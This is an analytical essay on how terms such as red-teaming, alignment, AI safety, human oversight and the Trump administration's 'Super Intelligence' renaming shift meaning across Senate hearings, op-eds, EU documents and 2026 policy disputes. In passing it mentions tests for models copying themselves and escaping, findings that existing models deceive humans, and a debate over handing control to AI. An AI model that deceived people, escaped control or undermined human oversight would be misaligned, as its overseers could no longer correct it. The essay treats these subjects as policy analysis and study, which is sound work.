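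Skilled testers look for trouble, so when they find none, that is stronger evidence of safety than the same number of trouble-free ordinary conversations. But attackers may try something the testers didn't think of, and the testers may have examined a different version of the model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) warns that red-teaming is "not a panacea", and explains that outsiders sometimes receive an early version without the final safeguards and that systems keep changing after release.

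Gillespie and colleagues describe a similar mistake about the testers. Organisers of red-teaming events have argued that their events were safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, but people may have needed help and not asked for it.

### The case for a loose term

A loose term can be useful when waiting for a precise definition would cause delay. The White House announced the DEF CON contest in May, and by August eight developers had opened their models to thousands of outsiders. NIST's guidelines for red-teaming weren't due until the following July. Hackers already knew the term "red-teaming", and companies used it for their internal tests, so officials could invite both groups without first negotiating a definition.

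The broad meaning of red-teaming also included discoveries that a strict one would have excluded. Outside testers of the speech feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without anyone intending it. Ahmad and colleagues report that the company then built safeguards and automated tests for this problem. A security team looking only for ways to compromise the system might have ignored the imitation. Feffer and colleagues compare much of the official enthusiasm for red-teaming to "security theater", but even they found that every exercise they studied had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

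This is a good defence of what officials did in the summer of 2023, but a weaker one of the October order, because by then a company's obligations to the government depended on what the term meant. The order partly solved this problem by listing specific subjects for the interim reports, which suggests that its drafters knew the definition was not enough on its own.

### Official and company practice in 2026

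By 2026 red-teaming had become one method among several. The EU's Code of Practice lists it with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. In the United States, the order of June 2026 relies on classified tests of hacking ability, which developers may decline. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems, similar to the DEF CON contest but without its emphasis on bias.

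Testing by the American and British institutes still depends on companies' consent. Ahmad and colleagues wrote in 2024 that red-teaming should be paired with thresholds set by someone outside the company. The EU's Code lets companies set its risk tiers and the American threshold is secret, so neither provides a published standard that outsiders can use to judge what a red team finds.

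## How do the terms change in hearings and opinion articles?

People at a hearing have less time to settle on wording than officials drafting a policy document. The officials who defined red-teaming for President Biden's order could compare drafts before anyone had to act on the definition, while a senator questioning a witness about AI in 2023 had seven minutes. A term could change meaning between the witness's answer and the senator's next question, although other people in the room could object. Someone writing an opinion article can choose whichever meaning suits the argument without being interrupted.

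### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

The chair, Richard Blumenthal, reminded Altman that he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman had written the sentence in a 2015 blog post about machines that might wipe people out, but he didn't correct Blumenthal. He said he expected jobs to improve and called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature".

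Marcus noticed the misunderstanding and, when his turn came, said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what it was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. This only partly cleared up the misunderstanding, because the answer was vague enough to cover both unemployment and extinction.

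Another correction, about the scope of a proposed moratorium, worked better. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus, who had signed their letter, told him that it covered only systems like GPT-5. Hawley's next question was about a moratorium on anything beyond GPT-4.

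Witnesses could also change a senator's meaning. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI to kill everyone, intentionally or not. Altman proposed safety standards in response, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". His example changed the subject from people using AI to a model acting by itself. A model could pass that test and still help people build a weapon. Kennedy asked Altman to send him the details and moved on.

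Kennedy also wanted plain English, which made some answers clearer. When Montgomery recommended "transparency and explainability", he asked what she meant by transparency. She said companies should disclose their training data and how their models perform. This is specific, but such disclosure would not tell loan applicants why they were refused, and she did not return to explainability.

Marcus asked for money for AI safety research and warned that the term "has a lot of complications in my field", because it covers both short-term and long-term safety. He wanted work on both. Kennedy then cut him off to hear from Altman, and no senator asked which kind of safety the other witnesses meant.

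### Who used the terms?

Few people at the May hearing used the research terms at all. A hand count of the spoken words in the transcript, which leaves out written submissions and includes every form of each word, gives these totals:

| Term | Times spoken | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| "Align", "aligned" or "alignment" | 4 | Altman |
| "AI safety" | 3 | Marcus |
| "Red teaming" | 2 | Altman |
| "Explainability" | 1 | Montgomery |
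| "Interpretability" | 0 | Nobody |

The senators talked about safety in general, but none used any of these terms. The count doesn't measure how well they understood the subjects. Blumenthal, for example, asked for independent testing without calling it red-teaming.

Altman used "align" four times, all in replies to Cory Booker, who was worried that a few companies would dominate AI. Altman said it mattered "what these systems get aligned to, whose values", and that society and governments should set the limits. Jha and colleagues call this social judiciousness. It presupposes that engineers can make a system follow the values they choose, which MIRI's researchers had considered the unsolved part of the problem. A senator who learned the word from Altman would have thought alignment was mainly about who chooses the values.

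It was also an odd answer to Booker's question, because a company could let the public choose a model's values and still own the model, set its price and decide who may use it.

Within a few minutes that morning, the word "values" went from meaning instructions for a chatbot to meaning the principles of competing political systems. Chris Coons of Delaware asked whether developers should give a model a set of principles, an approach called constitutional AI, instead of training it on many examples of harmful content. Altman said that giving models values was very important and that there were several technical ways to do it. Coons then told Montgomery that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked her how to promote AI that strengthens democracy and open markets. Altman had already used the political sense in his opening statement, saying that developers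 should build AI with "democratic values in mind" and that American leadership was therefore critical.

### The hearing of July 2023

The same subcommittee met again on 25 July. The witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, and Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had used the story of King Midas to explain alignment. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I.* transcript (2024), Blumenthal now spoke of human extinction and of AI that resists attempts to turn it off. He still called the loss of jobs potentially one of the worst nightmares, but he no longer treated it as the same fear as extinction. He had read the witnesses' written testimony and mentioned private conversations with Altman, and he had evidently learned from the process.

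These witnesses defined more of their terms. Amodei described red-teaming as adversarial testing "to uncover bad behavior" and interpretability as the science of trying to understand why AI systems behave as they do. Bengio said alignment meant that systems would "act as intended, in agreement with our values and norms". These two requirements can conflict when a developer intends something that society rejects.

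Hawley raised that conflict in different words. He began by asking who controlled the technology and pointed out that Google had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic. He then used "aligned" to describe a business arrangement, imagining Anthropic's AI "aligned and integrated and folded into Search", where it could hold people's attention and sell them things.

Amodei replied by explaining how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution. The constitution discourages misinformation, and he said the company focused on "the safety of the model". Hawley asked whether the constitution also included an instruction not to help huge companies make a profit. He argued that what counts as ethical depends on "who controls the technology", and that Google might see nothing wrong with capturing as much attention as possible.

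Amodei was talking about whether a company can control its model, and Hawley about whether the public can control the company. Solving one problem would not solve the other. Breaking up Google would not make Claude follow its constitution any better. A greedy owner might get more out of a perfectly obedient model than out of an unreliable one, so Hawley had good reason to be unsatisfied with the answer.

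In his opening statement, Russell said that social media companies had trained their algorithms to maximise clicks, and that the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating users and polarising societies. He presented this as a case of misspecified objectives, which he called the King Midas problem. Hawley would probably have recognised it as corporate greed. It seems to be both, because the companies chose a goal that served their business and the algorithms reached it in a harmful way.

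In another exchange, the subject shifted from data sharing to interpretability. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was promoting a bill to make social media platforms share data with researchers. Amodei supported transparency "as a broader issue" and mentioned his company's work on "looking inside" AI systems to learn why they make decisions. Klobuchar said "Okay" and gave the floor to a colleague. Both favoured transparency, but sharing data with outsiders and understanding how a neural network works are separate things, and a company can do either without the other.

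Blumenthal used "red teamed" in a sense that doesn't require an adversary. Anthropic had spent months with biosecurity experts testing whether Claude could help someone misuse biology. Amodei compared the young science of testing AI to the early days of aviation, when nobody knew how to tell whether a plane would crash. Blumenthal replied that modern military aircraft are "certainly red teamed to avoid misdirection and mistakes". An adversary might cause misdirection, but ordinary mistakes happen without one, and engineers usually call the search for them testing.

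The looser meaning did little harm here. Blumenthal thought voluntary commitments were too vague, so he wanted the law to specify who carries out the tests and with what expertise. That request would have been sensible under either meaning, and it was more specific than the definition of red-teaming that the White House issued three months later.

People at the July hearing also used "align" in its everyday sense. Blumenthal said that the White House's principles "align with" what senators had been saying, and Amodei told Blumenthal that he was "spiritually" very aligned with a proposal about testers. A search for the word would find Bengio's technical term, Hawley's business arrangement and these expressions of agreement, so a count of the results would be a poor measure of how much anyone had discussed alignment research.

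### How a Senate forum lost the word "alignment"

In the autumn of 2023, four senators led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine meetings on AI called Insight Forums. The eighth, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The meetings were private, so the public can read the participants' written statements but not the discussions.

The statements differ on what alignment is about. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, in his *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. He told the senators that they couldn't reuse the methods of the past fifty years, because general AI was different. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wrote in her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) about ensuring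 that AI "aligns with its designers' goals". She was sceptical of fears about "God-like AI".

Omaar's wording is close to the original technical problem but doesn't require a superhuman machine. A company could work on alignment in her sense without believing any of Bourgon's predictions. Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, likewise dismissed "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). The forum's title placed alignment next to doomsday, which made it harder to separate the research problem from the forecast.

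People who described the forum kept the doomsday part of its title and dropped the research term. A preview by Axios (2023) introduced the subject as "doomsday scenarios" and gave the full title further down. In the *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer described the meeting as being about long-term risks and "preventing doomsday scenarios". The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* used the word in its headline, even though Schumer had told reporters that the panelists took a calmer approach.

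Schumer's summary was calmer too. In the *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he spoke of "immediate and long-term risks" and of safety and security controls. In May 2024, the four senators of the AI Working Group published a roadmap for AI policy, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which listed the meeting as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

The later title dropped "alignment", the only word in the original that referred to a research problem rather than a bad outcome. A senator who saw only the later title could not have guessed that part of the meeting was supposed to be about making AI do what people intend. Dropping "doomsday" was easier to justify, because the word had perhaps become embarrassing and a title about risks was fairer to participants like Ng and Omaar.

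### Two essays from 2023

Opinion writers used the same terms to argue for opposite policies. On 29 March 2023, *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher who had illustrated alignment with a strawberry on a plate. He was responding to the letter that Hawley and Marcus later discussed, and he thought its proposed six-month pause was far too short. He wanted governments to stop all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

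This proposal makes sense only if alignment means preventing a superhuman machine from killing people. Yudkowsky argued that alignment research was far behind research on making AI more capable, and that humanity would not get a second try if the first superhuman system had the wrong goals. He defined safety as "not killing literally everyone". His argument does not apply to a chatbot that insults people, because that harm would not justify bombing a data centre.

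*Why AI Will Save the World*, published by the investor Marc Andreessen in June 2023, treats "AI safety" and "AI alignment" as names for different movements. Andreessen wrote that people who feared AI would kill everyone had used the term "AI safety", and that people worried about harms to society, such as hate speech and misinformation, used the newer term "AI alignment". He asked whose values AI was supposed to be aligned with. He predicted, based on his experience of social media, that governments and activists would keep demanding more restrictions once companies had a system for imposing them. He accepted some limits, for example on child pornography and incitement to violence, but warned readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI.

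Andreessen's history of the word is mostly backwards. Soares and Fallenstein used "aligned" for smarter-than-human systems in 2014, and Yudkowsky still used the term that way about ten weeks before Andreessen's essay. But Andreessen had noticed a real change, because by 2023 companies also used "alignment" for training chatbots to be helpful and inoffensive. Three weeks before the essay, Altman had explained the term to Booker in almost the same way as Andreessen, as a question of whose values a system should follow. Altman wanted governments and society to set the limits, which Andreessen feared.

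His warning about speech is reasonable when applied to what a chatbot is allowed to say. Chatbots may become a main source of information for many people, and a company that can train its model to refuse racist jokes can also train it to refuse political criticism. The Trump administration's order on "woke AI" later treated this kind of influence as a problem for government purchasing.

The warning has little to do with Yudkowsky's fear, which Andreessen answered separately. He argued that AI is computer code, not a living thing, and so has no goals and can't want to kill anyone. But a system doesn't need to be alive to pursue an objective its designers would regret, as Russell's example of the vacuum cleaner shows. One can still doubt that such a system will ever be powerful enough to threaten humanity.

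Both writers saw that the words had become confusing. Andreessen mentioned that some people who feared extinction had proposed the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" for their subject, which he thought was at least clear. Yudkowsky complained in the 2024 dispute over "safety" that one name was covering two problems. Under Andreessen's definition, the article in *Time* would be proposing to bomb data centres to stop offensive speech, which neither man meant.

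### Risk in European policy documents and the press

Two essays by famous people can't show how most writers used these terms. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) examined a broader range of texts. It studied how discussion of risk in EU policy-related documents and media articles shifted around the spread of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT's release and around the introduction of the AI Act. The study combined software that finds patterns in language with qualitative content analysis, in which researchers interpret the texts themselves.

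Kajava and colleagues found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing power between regions, education and "AI literacy", and the consequences of risks that occur at a large scale. In the American hearings, by contrast, senators kept returning to jobs, elections and the mistakes Congress had made with social media. Alignment is not among the main themes that Kajava and colleagues report, which fits its small role in the AI Act.

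Their findings are about topics, so they give only indirect evidence about what terms mean. An emphasis on cybersecurity could reflect worry about attacks on AI systems or about criminals using AI to attack other targets. To tell which, a researcher would have to decide what the writer meant in each passage, as with "align" in the July hearing.

### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026 the argument was more about whether people should give machines control than whether machines might take it. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic staff thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The article's headline was about "surrendering human free will".

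Delegation, oversight and surrender are easy to confuse. People delegate when they let an AI system do a task or make a decision and can still take it back. They keep oversight if they can check what the system does and correct it. They surrender a decision when they can no longer take it back. If a hospital let AI choose patients' drug doses, but had doctors review them and could switch the system off if it did badly, it would be delegating the decision with oversight, not surrendering it.

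Mills moved between "decision-making power", authority, control, agency and free will as if each led to the next. She attributed the connection to critics, who called it a slippery slope. Supporters of handing over decisions also helped to blur the difference, because their main example was the self-driving car. They argue that if such cars are safer than human drivers, it is reasonable for people to drive much less. This is a good argument for delegating a task, but a poor one for letting AI run a country, because passengers still choose where to go and voters can ban the cars.

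The rivals Mills quoted were mostly talking about something larger than a task. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Wang's statement rules out government by AI but is compatible with much automation. Altman's is harder to apply, since someone who lets AI write software or manage a factory might feel they had gained or lost agency.

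Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei distinguished government from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he thought giving AI more independence in such tasks was clearly desirable in many cases. But he also thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

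| Speaker | Wording | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Critics, as Mills reported them | A slippery slope to "forfeiting free will" | Decisions of every kind, since giving up some may lead to giving up the rest |
| Wang | No "handover" of society | Control of society as a whole |
| Altman | "Agency over the future" | Not specified |
| Anthropic's spokesperson | Human control and oversight | The ability to oversee Claude |
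| Amodei | "Self-determination" | Government, but not every task |

Amodei's distinction is the clearest of these, but it doesn't account for all the evidence Mills collected. In February, Amodei told the *New York Times* that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which fits his description of a task. That month he also told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. Firing a weapon is a task, but deciding whom the state may kill is among the most serious powers a government has. Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that people shouldn't allow a drone to select its own targets.

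Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes something even harder to call a task, a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. That would be a form of government, though he offered it as one possibility and didn't recommend it. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Still, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

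Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that only some of them thought it was good. Somebody who predicts that people will give up control may be trying to prevent it. In its 2023 statement to the Senate, for instance, MIRI predicted a loss of control and gave this as a reason to act.

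The dispute was also about business and politics. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" and "AI should be just a tool" without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Altman and Montgomery had both called AI a tool in the May 2023 hearing, so the tool slogan was at least three years old. Amodei's motives are open to similar suspicion, since Anthropic had gone public a week earlier and some executives feared that talk of handing over decisions would feed a public backlash.

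Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Evaluators can test this more easily than a promise to protect free will, because they can check whether a model accepts correction. But a model that accepted every correction could still end up running much of an economy if people stopped correcting it.

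## What changed when the US government renamed AI "Super Intelligence"?

Researchers use "superintelligence" for a machine that would far outthink people at nearly everything. When Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society to AI, he was referring to a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By then President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", including the least capable systems.

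### What agencies must write

On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It also commits the executive branch to "not acknowledge" the old words "in any applicable setting". Hendrix (2026) quotes this passage in full in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* It is unclear what "not acknowledge" means in practice, since agencies presumably still have to answer letters that use the term "AI".

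The order doesn't change the wording of statutes, which a president can't amend, or of regulations, contracts, grants and other documents that the government has already issued, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The order also sets no date for the switch. A federal web page that still says "AI" therefore breaks no rule, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out.

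The order gives "Super Intelligence" the definition that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That definition, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces, covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives set by people. Such systems perceive an environment, automatically turn what they perceive into a model, and use the model to suggest options.

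### A lunch forecast

Suppose the canteen of a federal hospital has a small program that predicts how many lunches to cook. Every night it compares past sales with the number of appointments on the same days and fits a straight line to them:

lunches = 60 + 0.5 × appointments

With 700 appointments tomorrow, it predicts 410 lunches, and the kitchen cooks 410.

People set the program's objective, which is to waste little food. The program takes in facts about the hospital, fits its model without help and makes a prediction that affects the real world. It fits the statute well, although a lawyer might argue that reading an appointment list isn't "perceiving" an environment. A memo about the program written after September should therefore call it Super Intelligence.

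The statute's definition was already broad, and even calling the canteen program "AI" would have been a slight exaggeration. But "super" makes a claim about how intelligent a system is, which "artificial" does not. The order justifies the new name by citing what "today's frontier systems" can do, then applies it to every system that the old definition covers.

### Where the research term came from

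The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an intelligence explosion. Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" in a 1998 paper to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common. Soares and Fallenstein used it in the title of their alignment agenda that same year.

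Bostrom's definition requires a system to outperform the best humans in almost every field, so a chess program that no grandmaster can defeat doesn't count. The statute has no such requirement, because it doesn't compare machines with people.

The order renames AI "Super Intelligence", but researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a machine that they fear. For anyone who follows the order, the term now covers nearly all the software that researchers would call AI.

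Spelling is supposed to distinguish the government's name for AI from the industry's term, since the industry usually writes one word and the order uses two, with capitals. The difference can't be heard in a speech, and it hasn't been kept very well in print either. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), which covers a bill against superintelligence in the industry's sense, spelled Trump's new name as one word the day after he announced it.

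### A ban with two readings

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled that bill on 23 September. It would ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, though only the president can formally do so, and called for the ban again. The bill hasn't moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, but Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026).

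A safety researcher uses "ban superintelligence" to mean that a particular kind of machine should never be built. An official who has adopted the renaming order's terminology would take the phrase to mean banning all AI, including the software a hospital uses to predict how many lunches to cook.

A court wouldn't make this mistake, because the bill has its own definition, but that definition also differs from the research one. Both news reports describe a ban on systems that exceed human cognition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, describes systems that "match or exceed" it across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Matching human cognition is the lower bar of artificial general intelligence. The summary also includes any system that could "easily be modified" to reach that level, and any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

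| System | The order | Research sense | The bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch forecast | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program that beats every human | Yes | No | No |
| A leading language model of 2026 | Yes | No, or not yet | Arguable |
| A system as good as people at most mental work | Yes | No | Yes |
| A system far beyond the best people in nearly every field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row will probably cause the most argument in Congress. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. But the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, and experiments have already found deception in existing models. So opponents could fairly call the bill broader than its title, regardless of the White House's vocabulary.

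The two vocabularies could do real damage in diplomacy. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligent AI. Hendrix reports that after Trump's speech at the United Nations on 22 September, a State Department official told American diplomats to change every reference to artificial intelligence in their "documents and positions" to Super Intelligence. If the bill passed and both instructions stood, the same diplomats would have to promote SI while proposing a ban on superintelligence. They could manage this with careful drafting, but interpreters would find the distinction hard to convey.

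The same ambiguity affects statements by OpenAI's leaders. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Two months earlier, Brockman had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on behalf of OpenAI, as a company that already develops it. The word meant different things in the two documents, so he didn't contradict himself. The November proposal depends less on the word than the bill does, because it suggests setting the limits by how well a model predicts text.

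### Reasons and objections

Trump has disliked the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he launched the AI Action Plan and said the technology was "not artificial, it's genius". That December he tried "supreme intelligence" instead. At the United Nations he complained that "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. In *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, Stanciuc (2026) found no other consultation mentioned in the order.

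The White House's official reason is that the old name suggests tools that merely copy human thinking, while current systems amplify human ingenuity and do things nobody foresaw when the name was new. The term's history partly supports this. John McCarthy introduced "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, and the proposal was about getting machines to simulate intelligence. But "artificial" can also just mean made by people, as in "artificial light", which is real light.

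Hendrix doubts that accuracy had much to do with the change and links it to Trump's wish to look dominant, especially over China. Trump has repeated that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins". But on 4 December he conceded that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

Experts told the military press that the term was "more aspirational than accurate" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). Lawyers had a more practical objection. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey warned companies that they would have to manage two vocabularies, because state laws, contracts and supplier questionnaires would keep using "AI". Wiley expects "SI" to appear in federal solicitations, which agencies use to invite bids. If a solicitation included a question about whether a catering firm's software uses Super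 Intelligence, a manager who knows the term from the news would answer no, which would be wrong if the firm uses the software to forecast lunch orders.

A legal definition might have helped. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one, along with any changes to the existing definition of AI. No draft seems to have become public by 6 December, when Giella was still using the old statute to explain the term. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, since the draft goes to the president and not straight to Congress.

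### Who uses the new name

Giella found that officials mostly adopted the new term, but not consistently. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, introduces it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names, including "AI-extended Interfacial Separations". NIST posted a notice that it was updating its communications.

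Some company leaders adopted the term quickly. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on a call with Meta's investors. They had reason to please the president, who has called people still saying "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". In November Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, corrected a reporter who asked whether AI might have caused a failure that had just grounded every flight in the country. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he said. Hendrix thought he was almost joking, but social media users were unkind about the remark.

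California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order under which state agencies go on writing "artificial intelligence", whatever name the federal government prefers. Many leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, so they now deal with state and federal governments that insist on different terms.

Congress may well refuse to use the new name too. On 1 December Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from next year it would not call AI "SI", except for a frontier language model "close to" or past "the high bar of super intelligence". His exception nearly matches the research sense of the term, but the words "close to" make it looser. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills now in circulation for regulating the most advanced models: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. None has "Super Intelligence" in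 its short title, and one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican.

### The Accord signed the same day

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day Trump signed the order. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, which seem to be a company's internal controls, its internal audits, outside audits and scrutiny by its board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the deal as "police yourselves". Casar had objected to this kind of arrangement six days earlier, saying that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk.

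The promises became more definite in December. A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the companies, and on 3 December the White House announced that the companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. Minimum standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), after the auditors are due to be hired. The White House says the auditors will "monitor model safety", although the same administration had removed "safety" from the name of its testing institute.

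These duties depend on what "Super Intelligence" means. If the term had its research meaning in the Accord, a company could sign, point out that it hadn't built any, and hire nobody. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the term there means AI in general, and the December deadlines make sense only on that reading. But a definition this broad doesn't help auditors decide which systems to examine, because under the order it covers both Google's spam filter and its most powerful unreleased model. The January standards will have to separate such systems, probably by capability or by the amount of computing used in training.

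For now, the six named firms are bound, if at all, only by their promises to take particular steps by particular dates. Those promises would be the same if the agreement were called an Accord on Artificial Intelligence. The name would start to matter if the White House gave the Accord legal force, which Open Magazine reports it is considering. Companies that hadn't signed would then need to know whether they make Super Intelligence. The current definition includes the lunch program, so the firm that wrote it would count as making Super Intelligence.

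## Why do meanings shift, and do official definitions prevent it?

President Trump renamed AI by executive order, so the date and the official reasons are on record. Most other changes of meaning left no such record. The idea of "concept creep", which Fearnley and Habli apply to AI safety, describes the direction of such changes better than their cause.

There are at least four possible causes, and they predict different things.

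| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers already disagree | Policy documents repeat splits that are older in the research | Officials favour meanings that few researchers prefer |
| Speakers exploit double meanings | A speaker makes a broad claim, then falls back on a narrow definition when challenged | Speakers keep to one meaning, or gain nothing from the other |
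| Vague words help groups cooperate | Joint documents are loose, while each group's own documents are specific | Groups fall out over the word once work starts |
| Drafters need terms they can enforce | Meanings change most in passages that create duties | Duties rest on words that nobody has defined |

### Disagreement among researchers

Officials who look up "alignment" in the research literature will find more than the three meanings already described. Jha and colleagues also list "thick", "collective", "socioaffective" and "decolonial" alignment. They argue that technical-looking definitions often hide a disagreement about values. For example, an official who copies a definition of alignment as following the user's intentions puts the user's wishes ahead of everyone else's, perhaps without noticing.

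Asking researchers what they mean doesn't fully solve this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many of them would endorse a wide definition of AI safety but work with a narrower one. In 2023, the British government also used a wide definition in its summit briefing but set a narrow agenda for the summit itself. This is consistent with officials taking both meanings from researchers, but it doesn't prove that they took either.

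### Glosslighting

Most words have several related meanings, which is usually harmless. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call the harmless kind "innocent polysemy". Polysemy becomes "strategic" when a speaker benefits from having two meanings available at once, as in a pun or an advertisement aimed at two audiences. The three coined "glosslighting" for the kind they object to in AI. A glosslighter uses a technical term that evokes a familiar and often impressive meaning, but can deny having meant it by pointing to the technical definition.

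One example is "hallucination". A person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there, but a language model has no perceptions. It produces a likely sequence of words, which sometimes includes a citation to a book that doesn't exist. Calling this a hallucination suggests that a mind has briefly gone wrong, and it allows headlines such as one reporting a chief executive's claim that AI models hallucinate less than humans. If someone objects that a program has no mind, a researcher can reply that the word just names a type of error.

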